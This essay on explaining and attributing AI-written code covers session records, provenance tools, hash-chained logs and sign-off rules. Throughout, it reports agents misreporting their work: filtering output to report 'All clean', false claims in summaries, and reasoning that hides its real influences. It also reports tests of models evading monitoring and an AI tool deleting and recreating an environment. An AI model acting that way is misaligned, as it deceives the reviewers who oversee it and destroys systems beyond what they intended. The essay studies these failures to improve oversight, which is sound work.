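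Wang and colleagues excluded commercial models because those usually hide their reasoning, as Claude Code and Codex mostly do. Reasoning traces may also be getting less informative, even for the companies that can read them in full. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

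OpenAI based the finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Those tests were about catching misbehaviour, and a trace that is poor for that purpose could still accurately explain why the model wrote a retry loop. But OpenAI also concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Some safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that its new architecture would lead other companies to build models whose reasoning people can't read at all. A company that plans to rely on reasoning traces would therefore depend on something its vendor can change with the next model.

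### Whether reviewers find more with the transcript

A session record that doesn't fully explain the code could still be useful if it helped reviewers find what was wrong. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI reviewers, all running GPT-5.6 Sol. Three coding agents each completed 113 programming tasks, producing 339 changes to review. The "trajectory" is the transcript of an agent's run on one task, without a separate reasoning trace.

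The changes had no human reviews to compare the AI reviewers' comments with, so a model compared each change with a reference solution and commented on the problems, producing 882 comments in total. Luo and colleagues had tested this method on 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, where it recovered 81% of the human comments. They then measured what share of the 882 problems the AI reviewers found. Every reviewer had the diff and the repository.

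| What else the reviewer received | Share of problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full transcript | 25.9% |
| Only the messages between user and agent | 29.0% |
| The full transcript, with instructions to turn it first into a list of questions linked to evidence | 30.4% |

The full transcript helped in four of six combinations of coding agent and review tool and slightly hurt in the other two. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of its text. The list of questions did best, particularly on the 51 problems that explained why a change had failed its task. It raised the share of those problems found from 22.9% to 40.4%. A typical review with the list cost $1.13 to $2.06, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 with the diff alone.

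An agent's false claim about its code can still help a reviewer by pointing to something to test. In one example, an agent adding a feature to a data conversion library wrote that its new code would still use any conversion functions that developers had registered. The reviewer tested this by registering a function that always returns 999, and the new code ignored the function and returned 1.

The gain may be smaller than it appears in the table. The transcript includes the user's request, but reviewers who had only the diff got no task description. Some of the improvement could come from reviewers knowing what the user wanted, which they could also learn from a good pull request description. Luo and colleagues did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so the better scores may have come with more false alarms. They also did not study human reviewers or test whether a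 reviewer could explain the code afterwards, which accountability requires.

Ruth's transcript would have helped a reviewer less than the transcript in the example. Her agent stated its assumption only in the reasoning trace, so a reviewer who had only the messages and actions would have had to notice that nobody had opened the documentation.

### Asking a model to explain the code afterwards

If the record is gone, the engineer can paste the retry loop into a new session and ask why it relies on the order number. The model has no memory of the old session, so it can only write an explanation that fits the code, and the same forty lines could have been written for many different reasons.

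In Ruth's case, the model's explanation might be that the "reference" field works as an idempotency key and prevents duplicate charges. That is a natural reading of the loop, but it repeats the original mistake as if it were an established fact about the processor. The engineer would have no sign that it was an assumption.

The coherence of an explanation is not evidence that it is accurate. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even when every step in a chain of reasoning is consistent with the next, an observer can't tell genuine step-by-step reasoning from a story the model made up to suit the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on model reasoning, describes models that changed their answers because of an irrelevant cue, such as the order of the options, and then gave logical-sounding reasons that hid it. Those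 models were explaining their own answers within the same response, and a new session asked to explain existing code has even less information to work from.

Reopening the original session, if the tool still has it, is better because the model can consult the log. But the model's explanation to the user may still leave things out. Young searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but 28.6% of the answers that followed. That was a rough count on exam questions, but it is a reason to read the log directly where possible.

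Asking a model is still worthwhile if the question is about the code and not its history. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported fixing a missing database table. When the user said the error remained, the agent reread its routine and found that the routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run. A model that reads Ruth's loop could likewise list the code's assumptions, and an engineer could check each one against the processor's documentation. The result would be a sound justification or a bug report, as long as nobody records it as the reason the code was written that way.

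### Running the session again

The engineer could instead restore the old version of the code, give the same model Ruth's instructions and watch what it does. Engineers routinely reproduce faults this way in ordinary software, where the same input gives the same output. A coding session is less repeatable because a model normally picks each piece of text with some randomness. A small early difference can grow, since whatever the agent reads or runs next becomes part of its input. If it opens the processor's documentation at the third step, for example, it may write a different loop.

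Researchers can reduce the randomness by fixing certain settings, as Young did, but everything else that shaped the session is harder to restore. The libraries, web pages and test servers may have changed, the vendor may have withdrawn the model, and Anthropic's exports leave out the system prompt. Yang and colleagues state that no one can rebuild the original environments of the sessions they studied from the transcripts.

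Runs differ enough to affect how researchers design their experiments. Wang and colleagues restarted each run just before the agent submitted its code, because restarting from the step with the mistake could have produced code too different to compare with the original. Results varied even on the much simpler task of listing the problems in 100 fixed pull requests, where Luo and colleagues got 118, 112 and 111 comments on three attempts. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) lists run-to-run variance among the things that can distort coding agents' benchmark scores.

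Khan and K S report a replay that gives identical results each time. The results don't vary because the program only rereads the stored log and recalculates its statistics, without running a model. The replay also needs the log to exist, and they stress that nobody can reconstruct history that a tool failed to capture.

Many reruns can still show how an agent tends to behave. Suppose the company repeats Ruth's task 20 times, and in 17 of those runs the agent trusts the "reference" field without checking it. The original agent probably did the same, and other code from that agent may contain similar assumptions, so the company should search for them. If it happens in only two of the 20 runs, the reruns show that the assumption is uncommon but don't explain why the agent made it in Ruth's session.

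### The risk of false comfort

Keeping session records could be worse than keeping none if people believe them too readily. Without a record, an engineer at least knows that the reason is missing. A clear but unfaithful trace may lead the engineer to stop looking and an auditor to count the change as explained. Young raises the same concern about monitoring, warning that reasoning traces give "a false sense of security" when they omit real influences.

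The usual reply is that the logged actions are evidence even if the reasoning text is unreliable. This is convincing for questions about what happened. The engineer can learn from the actions and messages alone that the agent never opened the documentation, that the test relied on a simulated processor and that nobody warned Ruth about duplicates. The head of payments could then judge whether Ruth had been careless, which she could not do from the code. She still wouldn't know why the agent trusted the field, but she needs that less, because the remedy is to check the documentation whatever the agent's reason was.

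A log of an agent's actions can also mislead, since the agent chooses which commands to run and how much of the output to keep. The agent that reported "All clean" had filtered the output itself. A careful reader can discover the problem because the log includes the filtering command, but a false reason in a trace may look exactly like a true one.

The objection is therefore strongest against records that contain only the agent's own account. A company might keep a short summary by the agent instead of the full log, because a summary takes less space and is less likely to contain passwords. If such summaries were as unreliable as the reports that Yang and colleagues examined, more than a third would contain a false or unsupported claim, and the company would no longer have the log to check them against.

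## Ways to record sessions and tie them to code

The engineer who investigated the double charge needed the log of Ruth's session ten weeks after it ended and had only a commit to start from. Several tools are now meant to connect commits to session logs, and four tests show how much each would have helped. The record must be complete, covering everything in the session that affected the code, including failed runs and the work of sub-agents. It must have a link that takes an engineer from a line of code to the right part of the record. It must have integrity, meaning that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Somebody must also retain it for as long as people may ask about the code. Ruth's transcript was fairly complete apart from the hidden reasoning, but it failed the other three tests.

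### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open specification for recording which lines of a codebase came from AI and which conversation produced them. Cursor published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments in January 2026. Its supporters include Cloudflare, Vercel and the team behind Google's coding agent Jules, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a blog post by another maker of coding agents.

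The specification requires very little. A record for Ruth's change might contain the following.

| Field | Invented value | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification version, record identifier, time | 0.1.0, a random identifier, the time of the edit | Yes |
| Revision (the commit's identifier) | 7c1e40a | No |
| File path | payments/charge.py | Yes |
| Line range | 61 to 90 | Yes |
| Contributor | AI, with the model's name | No |
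| Content hash | A short fingerprint calculated from lines 61 to 90 | No |
| Conversation address | A web address at the tool's vendor | No |

The contributor can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The content hash lets a tool recognise the same lines after they move within a file or to another file. The specification's examples use MurmurHash, which was designed for speed and not to resist forgery, so the hash helps to find code but does little to reveal tampering.

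Suppose the engineer wants to know why line 84 of the payment file sends the order number. The lookup has four steps:

1. `git blame` prints the revision that last changed the line, 7c1e40a. With an extra option it also prints the line's number at that revision, which was 72, because someone has since added twelve lines above it.
2. The engineer finds the trace record for revision 7c1e40a and the payment file.
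3. Line 72 falls within the range 61 to 90, and the entry for that range has a conversation address.
4. The engineer opens the address and reads the session.

Any step can fail. `git blame` may stop at a commit that only re-indented the line. The revision field is optional, and step 2 fails without it. The specification's minimal example leaves it out. Rebases and merges can also give the code a new revision, and Cursor leaves each tool to handle this. The conversation address is optional too. Cursor doesn't define storage either, so a tool may keep its traces in local files, a database or anywhere else, for any length of time.

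If the address is missing or dead, the engineer can learn which model wrote lines 61 to 90 and on what day, but not why. Cognition's claim that a repository with traces will "always be able to link back to the context that created it" is true only while every vendor keeps every conversation at the same address. Still, there is a good argument for linking instead of copying, because conversations can be very long and storing them elsewhere keeps personal data out of the traces.

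The format was evidently still a draft when Cursor published it. Its formal rules allow only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, but the specification's own sample records are marked 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject them.

### Git notes and Git AI

Adding a session link to an old commit's message would change the identifiers of that commit and every later one, because Git chains commits together. A Git note avoids this because it is text stored separately from the commit, under the commit's identifier. Ruth's company could attach a note to her commit ten weeks late without changing the commit.

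Git notes are stored separately from commits, so people easily overlook or lose them. con/serve's *git-memento*, an entry in a catalogue of archiving tools, explains that `git log` hides notes by default, `git clone` doesn't fetch them, and GitHub's website doesn't display them. A rebase replays commits from a new starting point and gives them new identifiers, which leaves the notes behind unless software moves them. Notes also have weak integrity, because anyone with permission to write them can replace one without changing the identifier of the commit it describes.

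Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records in notes which agent session wrote each line. After each edit by a supported agent, a small program saves the difference from the previous state as a checkpoint. When the developer commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a note that lists line ranges by session, with the agent, the model, the person and the address of the transcript. It rewrites the notes after rebases and squashed merges, which otherwise often erase an agent's name. According to its *Changelog*, Git AI can now link a line to the tool call that wrote it and a sub-agent's transcript to its parent session. An engineer could then check whether a sub-agent had opened the processor's documentation.

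The changelog also shows how such a record becomes incomplete. Updates to Copilot, Codex and Cursor changed the names of their editing tools, and each change "silently left AI edits untracked" until Git AI was updated. In repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, developers' notes collided and Git AI lost some of them, so it built a separate server to hold them. Git AI has fixed these faults, but the vendors will presumably keep changing their tools.

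Git AI stores transcripts outside Git. According to *git-ai*, the project's introductory page, a single user's transcripts stay in a database on that person's computer, while teams can use Git AI's cloud or their own server. A solo developer's note therefore points to a file that is about as easy to lose as Ruth's.

The same page has an example of what a transcript adds. Someone asks why a program doesn't send its usage data through the standard library for the job. A model with access to the transcript answers that the developer had told the agent not to delay the program's exit. A model that can read only the code describes how the files fit together and gives no reason. The first answer comes from a new session that reads the old transcript, although Git AI presents this as talking to the agent that wrote the code.

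According to a banner on its website, Git AI is part of OpenAI. It supports Claude Code and Cursor, so OpenAI now owns a tool that companies may use to record the work of its competitors' agents. OpenAI seems to want its own products to link code to a record of how it was made. In November 2026 it announced that it would buy Pierre, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code. The Tribune's *OpenAI to acquire developer tools firm Pierre to expand Codex capabilities* reports an ambition to connect the code that companies release with their teams' decisions.

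### Storing the whole conversation

The git-memento extension puts the transcript itself in a Git note. The developer commits with a special command that includes the session's number. The program fetches the transcript from Codex's or Claude Code's local files, converts it to readable text, makes the commit and attaches the text. If Ruth had used it, the copy would still have existed after her tool's 30-day limit, and the engineer could have displayed it with one command.

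A team can also make git-memento block a merge if any commit lacks a note. The check tests only whether a note exists, so a commit can pass with the wrong transcript, or with one transcript when it was built from two sessions. Hand-written commits have no session to attach, so a strict check fails them too, which may tempt developers to attach something irrelevant. con/serve classed the tool as alpha software in March 2026. SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 409 stars for it a week after its creation, but stars show interest more than use. Agent Note, a similar tool, keeps the request and answer that led to each commit, with a list of the changed files.

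The company Entire sells a fuller version of the same idea. Its software divides a session into checkpoints, each with the agent's actions, the resulting code changes and the reasoning behind them. According to con/serve, the software stores full transcripts and file snapshots on separate branches of the repository, which lets a developer return to an earlier point in the session. In Scarlett's *Your Agent Sessions Belong in Your Codebase*, an Entire employee says that the software removes secrets by default and can store sessions in their own repository.

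### GitHub's links to session logs

GitHub's cloud agent, which works on GitHub's servers while the developer does something else, automatically links its commits to its logs. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author, and its message includes the address of the session log. Because the address is part of the message, every copy of the repository includes it, and changing it changes the commit's identifier. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* states that the commits are also signed, and that users can archive cloud sessions but not delete them. Anyone with access to the repository can read the sessions.

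This is the strongest link among the products, but the signature protects only the log's address. The log is on GitHub's servers, so a company that moves its code elsewhere would keep the address but might lose the log. Such moves may become more common. NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub* describes a rival host that Cursor launched in August 2026 and another that a former head of GitHub announced in October.

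Ruth's agent ran on her laptop, where Copilot's rules are different. Local sessions are private by default, and the developer can delete them. Copilot copies them to GitHub unless the developer opts out, but for business customers it does so only if an administrator has switched on a policy. The searchable history in the editor VS Code also cuts each user message to 1,000 characters and each reply to 5,000, according to VS Code's *Query session history with chronicle*. Since July 2026, some large customers have been able to collect the prompts, responses and tool calls from all versions of Copilot, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). They can keep the data as long as they like.

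| Design | Completeness | Link to the code | Integrity | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Trace | Attribution; reasons only at an optional address | Line to conversation | No protection against forgery | Undefined |
| Git AI | Transcripts, including some sub-agents' | Line to tool call | Writers can replace notes | One computer, or a team's store |
| git-memento | The conversations a developer attaches | Commit to session | Writers can replace notes | As long as the repository keeps its notes |
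| Entire | Transcripts with file snapshots | Code change to checkpoint | Depends on who can rewrite the branches | As long as the branches exist |
| GitHub's cloud agent | Session log | Commit to log | Signed address, unsigned log | On GitHub; users can't delete it |

None of these tools can store reasoning that the vendor withholds, so they probably would not have recorded the agent's assumption about the "reference" field.

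### Research designs that record reasons during the work

A session may cover several unrelated tasks, and a single prompt may be only "go with the first option". *Tracybot* (Albu, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) aims for a unit between the two, called a Tasklet, which groups the request that changed the code with the planning messages before it and the agent's replies. A developer can click a line in the editor to read the Tasklet behind it and see earlier Tasklets that changed the same line.

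Tracybot takes hidden snapshots of the code before and after each edit by the agent and links them to the commit with a Git note. To protect private experiments, it shares only snapshots of files that the developer committed. With Claude Code and Codex, it treats as planning up to five earlier messages that changed no files, so if Ruth had banned new infrastructure seven messages before asking for the loop, the Tasklet would have omitted the ban.

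A developer can also export a Tasklet as a decision record. For the retry loop, Tracybot would fill in Ruth's request and the two designs, and leave a blank for her to explain her choice.

Seven people discussed a demonstration of Tracybot in a focus group, and 24 answered a survey after looking at screenshots. Of those 24, 21 rated the Tasklet in the top half of a six-point scale for how clearly it represents what the developer wanted. Nobody in either group used the tool, and 19 of the survey respondents had at most two years of professional experience. The results suggest that the display is easy to read, but they don't show whether it helps anyone explain code.

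*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a program, then tests and repairs it in rounds. The system records why it changed each piece of code by storing the failed test, the failure message and the model's explanation with that code. In Ruth's session, this would have linked the line that limits retries to timeouts with the failed test for declined cards. The line for the order number would have had no entry, because no test failed because of it.

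Alssadi and colleagues tried TraceCoder on up to 30 small, single-file programs. With one model, 20.7% of the pieces of code had a recorded repair, and with a pair of other models, one writing the code and the other the tests, 30% did. The rest had never needed repair, so most of the code had no recorded reason. Some of the model-written tests also had the wrong expected answer, and a change made to pass such a test has a precise but wrong reason recorded for it.

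*AuditCoder* divides the task into subproblems before any code exists and gives each one an identifier and a contract, which sets out what the code may assume and what it must deliver. Every piece of code belongs to exactly one subproblem, and *AuditCoder* records checks and repairs under the same identifier. A contract for the retry loop might include the assumption that the processor ignores repeated requests with the same reference, which a reviewer could then see and question.

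*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) reports an audit of 200 programming exercises in which, on average, 97.25% of the final records had something in all four required fields: code, contract, origin and checks. This figure measures only whether the fields are filled, so a contract could still contain the agent's false belief about the processor. The system attempted 44 repairs, of which 30 passed hidden tests. Huang and colleagues have not measured whether the records help developers or tried the system on large repositories.

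### Hash-chained logs

None of these designs stops someone with enough access from editing a record after a failure. A hash-chained log makes such edits detectable. It uses a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text and that nobody can practically forge. Each entry's fingerprint covers its own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2), h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

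H is the hash function, and + joins the texts. Suppose Ruth's company logs three sessions. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth, retry loop, fingerprint of the transcript | None | 4b1d |
| 2 | Omar, refund page, fingerprint of the transcript | 4b1d | 9ae0 |
| 3 | Ruth, receipt emails, fingerprint of the transcript | 9ae0 | c27f |

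After the complaint, someone edits the first transcript so that the agent appears to have warned Ruth about duplicate charges. The edited text no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 1. If that person changes entry 1 to match, the fingerprint of entry 1 is no longer 4b1d and doesn't match the one in entry 2. Changing entry 2 then breaks the match with entry 3.

Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all three entries, so the company has to give the latest fingerprint, c27f, to an outsider such as an auditor. The recalculated log would end in a different fingerprint from the auditor's. Removing the last entry would leave the rest of the chain intact, but the auditor could detect that too because the log would no longer end in c27f.

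The chain can't reveal a session that nobody logged. If Omar wrote the refund page with an unregistered tool, Ruth's second session would become entry 2, and every fingerprint would match. Finding his session requires comparing the log with a separate source, such as the vendor's bill. The chain also shows only that a text is unchanged, so a statement in the log can still be false.

Some proposals sign information about individual commits. AIIR issues a receipt recording whether a person, a person with AI or a bot produced a change. *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft Internet standard, defines a signature over the state of the files in a commit. It leaves the definition of its public log to a later document. Both can strengthen attribution, but a signature on Ruth's commit would not explain the order number.

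### The case against keeping everything

A full transcript may contain passwords, access keys and a customer's details from a failed charge that the agent examined. If the transcript is in a Git note, everyone who fetches the notes gets a copy, and the company can't reliably delete every copy when the customer asks. Automatic filters remove many secrets because access keys have recognisable formats, but an unusual password or a customer's name in a sentence is much harder to detect.

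Transcripts also let managers watch developers closely. Cognition promotes "powerful management-level dashboards" as a benefit of Agent Trace, and some participants in the Tracybot survey warned about this. Scarlett found that developers objected to storing sessions with the code because the sessions were private or embarrassing, full of mistakes and harsh words to the agent. One of her colleagues expects the discomfort to pass, and she now agrees with him that sessions belong with the code. But developers who feel watched can use a personal chatbot instead, leaving the company with fewer records than before.

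Access rules reduce this risk but can also hinder investigations. In Git AI's team product, only the person who created a raw transcript can read it. This keeps a curious manager from reading Ruth's transcript, but the engineer investigating the double charge can't read it either until Ruth shares it. A rule that opened transcripts only for a named incident, and logged who read them, would better serve both privacy and investigation.

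Storage is a smaller problem. In one set of trials, TraceCoder's history took up more than five times as much space as the code, but the average database was only 47 kilobytes. Long sessions with large command outputs need far more space, and a repository that contains them all becomes slow to copy. Keeping the sessions on a separate server avoids this.

Company lawyers may have a stronger objection, because a transcript could help a customer who sued if it showed that the agent had warned Ruth about duplicates and she had told it to go ahead. A transcript showing that the agent never warned her could equally protect her. A company can defend deleting transcripts on a fixed schedule more easily than deleting them after a complaint, but it has to suspend the schedule once it expects a lawsuit.

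Vendors have their own reason to limit how much of their models' reasoning users can record, because a competitor could train a model on it. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024.

### How much to keep

A company can keep the full transcript, a redacted one or a short decision record. They preserve different parts of Ruth's session.

| Form | What an engineer could learn | Main weakness |
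|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Ruth's instructions, the rejected queue, the failed test, and that the agent never opened the documentation | Exposes secrets, personal data and the developer's conduct |
| Redacted transcript | Mostly the same | Filters miss some secrets and may remove evidence |
| Short decision record | That Ruth chose a loop because she had ruled out new infrastructure | Contains only what its author noticed and thought worth writing |

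Short records are easy to read and safe enough to keep with the code permanently. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes putting prompts and brief replies in the commit message or a Git note. In its example, the agent reports that it widened a heading's box from 10 to 12 pixels. That is enough detail for a cosmetic change, but an equally short reply about the retry loop would probably have left out the order number.

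Combining these methods works better than using any one alone. The team stores the full transcript with restricted access for a fixed period and keeps a decision record in the repository permanently. Someone checks the record against the transcript before the transcript is deleted. A hash-chained log keeps the session number and the transcript's fingerprint after that.

The fixed period should depend on how late faults appear. Thirty days was too short for Ruth's loop, which drew its first complaint after seventy days. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage entered the company's software about four months before the outage. A year would have covered both. Before the session closes, the developer can also ask the agent to list the assumptions it hasn't checked. The list may be incomplete, but if it had included the "reference" field, Ruth could have looked the field up in the processor's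 documentation before the release.

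## Sign-off and legal liability for code nobody has read

A company that keeps no session records can still adopt the simpler rule that whoever merges code is accountable for it. The rule costs nothing to introduce, gives an injured customer someone to complain to, and ought to make developers careful about what they merge. Whether the person accountable can also explain the code depends on what they did before merging it.

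### Signing, reading and understanding

Signing a change means accepting responsibility for it, by approving it or putting your name to it. Reading it means going through the diff, and understanding it means being able to say what the code does and what it depends on. People often do one without the others. Ruth's name is on the retry loop because the agent committed it from her laptop. Her colleague signed and read the change but didn't notice that it relied on the order number. Suppose that Omar, on another team, knew from connecting a different product to the same payment processor that the processor ignores the "reference" field. He understood the one fact that mattered, but nobody showed him the change.

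After the customer complains, the head of payments uses the signatures to identify Ruth and her colleague within a minute. She can reprimand them both and close the incident. But neither can explain why the loop relies on the order number, so the company doesn't know whether to look for the same mistake in the code that handles refunds.

A signature is better evidence that the signer understood the code if someone questioned them about it before the merge. But reviewers often approve changes without comment, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied.

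### The Linux kernel's sign-off

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and Android phones. Its contributors end each commit message with a "Signed-off-by" line giving their name. With this line they certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate is about copyright and contains no promise that the contributor has read the code or that it works.

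The Linux kernel project has added duties for AI-written code. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the code must review all of it, check the licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. Under these guidelines, they should name their tools, explain how they tested the change and include the prompts, or a summary if the session was long.

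Under these rules, Ruth's five-word commit message would not have been enough. She would have had to state that an agent wrote the loop and summarise her instructions, including the ban on new infrastructure. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the kernel, could then have asked why it was safe to send a charge twice, and could have rejected the change if she had no answer. The sign-off alone would have recorded only Ruth's name, but the maintainer's question would have exposed the assumption that sending a charge twice was safe.

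Until October 2026 the project also asked contributors to label AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled that the tag named the model so that the project could find commits made with its help if a court ruled against the model's maker on copyright, or if the model tended to introduce a certain type of security flaw. He couldn't say whether this would ever be useful. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected that the names were free advertising for proprietary software companies, and a later version of *AI Coding Assistants* asked only for the word "LLM" (large language model).

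Few people used the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found it on 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. At least one other maintainer had been removing the tags before accepting changes. About 30 senior developers agreed at a meeting on 8 October to abandon the tag, and by early November it was gone from the published policy. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that the duties to sign off and to understand the code were unaffected.

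Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision by arguing that contributors must understand their code, whatever tools they use. When another developer argued for a new form of disclosure, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembler, the language closest to machine instructions. His position is reasonable when code is merged, because a maintainer can question the contributor, but it is weaker years later, when the contributor may have left and nobody can tell whether an AI session ever existed.

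### Rules in other open-source projects

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found that 118 had rules on AI-assisted contributions. Of these, 78% allowed such contributions and 22% discouraged them. About half required disclosure, and 74% required a "human in the loop".

The last figure combines different demands. Keras, a machine learning library, holds the human author ultimately responsible, which is a rule about signing. Selenium, a tool for testing websites, requires the contributor to read, review and understand everything the AI produced. Storybook, a tool for designing web pages, requires a real person behind every pull request. Ruth would have met the Keras and Storybook rules without opening the diff. Hora and Robbes also count disclosure policies generously, including those that only encourage disclosure.

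Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has one of the strictest rules among projects that accept AI's help. Contributors must disclose every use of AI and be able to explain, without AI's help, what their changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system. This tests accountability almost directly, but contributors have to apply the test to themselves. Ruth could have described the loop accurately and believed in good faith that she understood it, because she didn't know there was an assumption to ask about. The rule would have stopped her only if a maintainer had asked how the processor handles repeated requests.

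PostgREST, which lets other programs query a database over the web, forbids contributions made with AI assistance. If contributors obey, every change has a human author whom the maintainers can ask about it. But the maintainers cannot reliably tell when someone breaks the rule, since detectors miss many agents' commits, and a contributor who breaks it has a strong reason to delete the record of the AI session. ClickHouse, a database, does not require disclosure and compares AI to a keyboard. That suits a project whose reviewers judge the code on its merits, but someone investigating the code later has no disclosure to start from.

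### The disputed rule at Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, written after a series of outages on the retail website, one of which lasted nearly six hours. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to the Financial Times, Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. The Decoder described the senior engineers as human filters for AI-generated code.

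Amazon called the reports of a new approval requirement false and said that only one of the outages it had reviewed involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. Fortune reported that, according to Amazon, less senior engineers do not need such approval. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the note and that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. She also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The accounts conflict on the approval rule, unless the note described a plan that Amazon then dropped.

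Amazon said that in the one outage that involved AI, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Attribution would correctly name the engineer, who made the change, but the reason for the change came from the tool. A sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered it. The reported rule applies to AI-assisted changes, so it might have covered this one if the engineer had mentioned the advice.

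A senior engineer's approval would have helped with the retry loop only if that engineer knew the processor, as Omar did, or had time to read its documentation. Otherwise, the approval would have put a third name on the change without anyone understanding it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined how people apportion blame after accidents with automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and mishandled the aircraft, and much of the public discussion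 treated the crash as simple pilot error.

Ruth had far more control than those pilots. She chose to use the agent, and she had until Thursday to check its forty-line diff, while the pilots had only a few minutes. Nothing obliged her to release code she hadn't checked, so some blame for the double charge belongs with her or with the colleague who approved the change. She resembles the pilots mainly in lacking information, because the agent gave her no sign of its assumption.

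The concept of a crumple zone fits better when a developer has little real choice, as at the company that He and colleagues studied. The chief technology officer there wanted twice as many merged pull requests, and a developer who refused to use agents, or a reviewer who read every line, might have missed that target. If the company punished someone for approving code that their workload left them no time to read, it would be using that person as a crumple zone, because the chief technology officer's decision made the mistake likely.

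In December 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their costs. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to change the system, and that the tool opted to "delete and recreate the environment". In a reply quoted by GeekWire, Amazon attributed the disruption to a user error in configuring access controls, not to a flaw in the tool. This explanation protects a product that Amazon sells, as Elish's theory would predict. It may also be correct, because whoever sets a tool's permissions controls what it can delete. To check it, an outsider would need the session log, the permission settings and the name of the person who chose them.

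### Releasing code without reading it

Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, announced on 23 July 2026 that he did not read any of the code his agents wrote, because he considered this the only way to benefit from their productivity. Instead, he surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints", including several kinds of automated test, quality metrics and mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code to check whether the tests detect them. He was very confident in code that passed these checks. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the statement and adds that Martin has since "walked back on his harness use". The harness is presumably this system of constraints, so the July statement may no longer describe how he works.

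Seemann, a programmer, at first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then dismissed this as a knee-jerk reaction, since reading never guaranteed correctness either. Code review is one of the better ways to find bugs, but some always get past it. He thinks AI could in principle do all the programming and checking, and that this process would only have to be better than the human one, not perfect, though he doesn't claim that it is better yet.

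Martin's method might have done better with the retry loop than Ruth's colleague did. A mutation testing tool could have removed the order number from the request, and every test would still have passed, because the simulated processor never charges twice. Ruth would have learned that no test depended on the order number and might have wondered what it was for. The tool could not have shown her that the real processor ignores it. Seemann notes that the most common mistake in test-driven development, where programmers write each test before the code, is leaving out a test.

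Someone who signs off on code without reading it can still say which checks it passed and why they thought those were enough, much as a factory manager can defend a sampling procedure without having inspected every bolt. A body judging whether the release was reasonable might accept that answer, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to repair a particular line.

Seemann worries mainly about who is held responsible when a defect reaches production. He imagines a developer telling a judge that the AI wrote the bug. The judge answers that he can't send an AI to prison but can sentence the person who signed off the release. Seemann supports this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which individual developers were blamed. The comparison exaggerates the danger of prison for an honest mistake. James Liang, an engineer imprisoned in the United States over the scandal, had pleaded guilty to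 helping design software that cheated emissions tests. Claims over an unnoticed bug are mostly civil claims for money, usually against the company.

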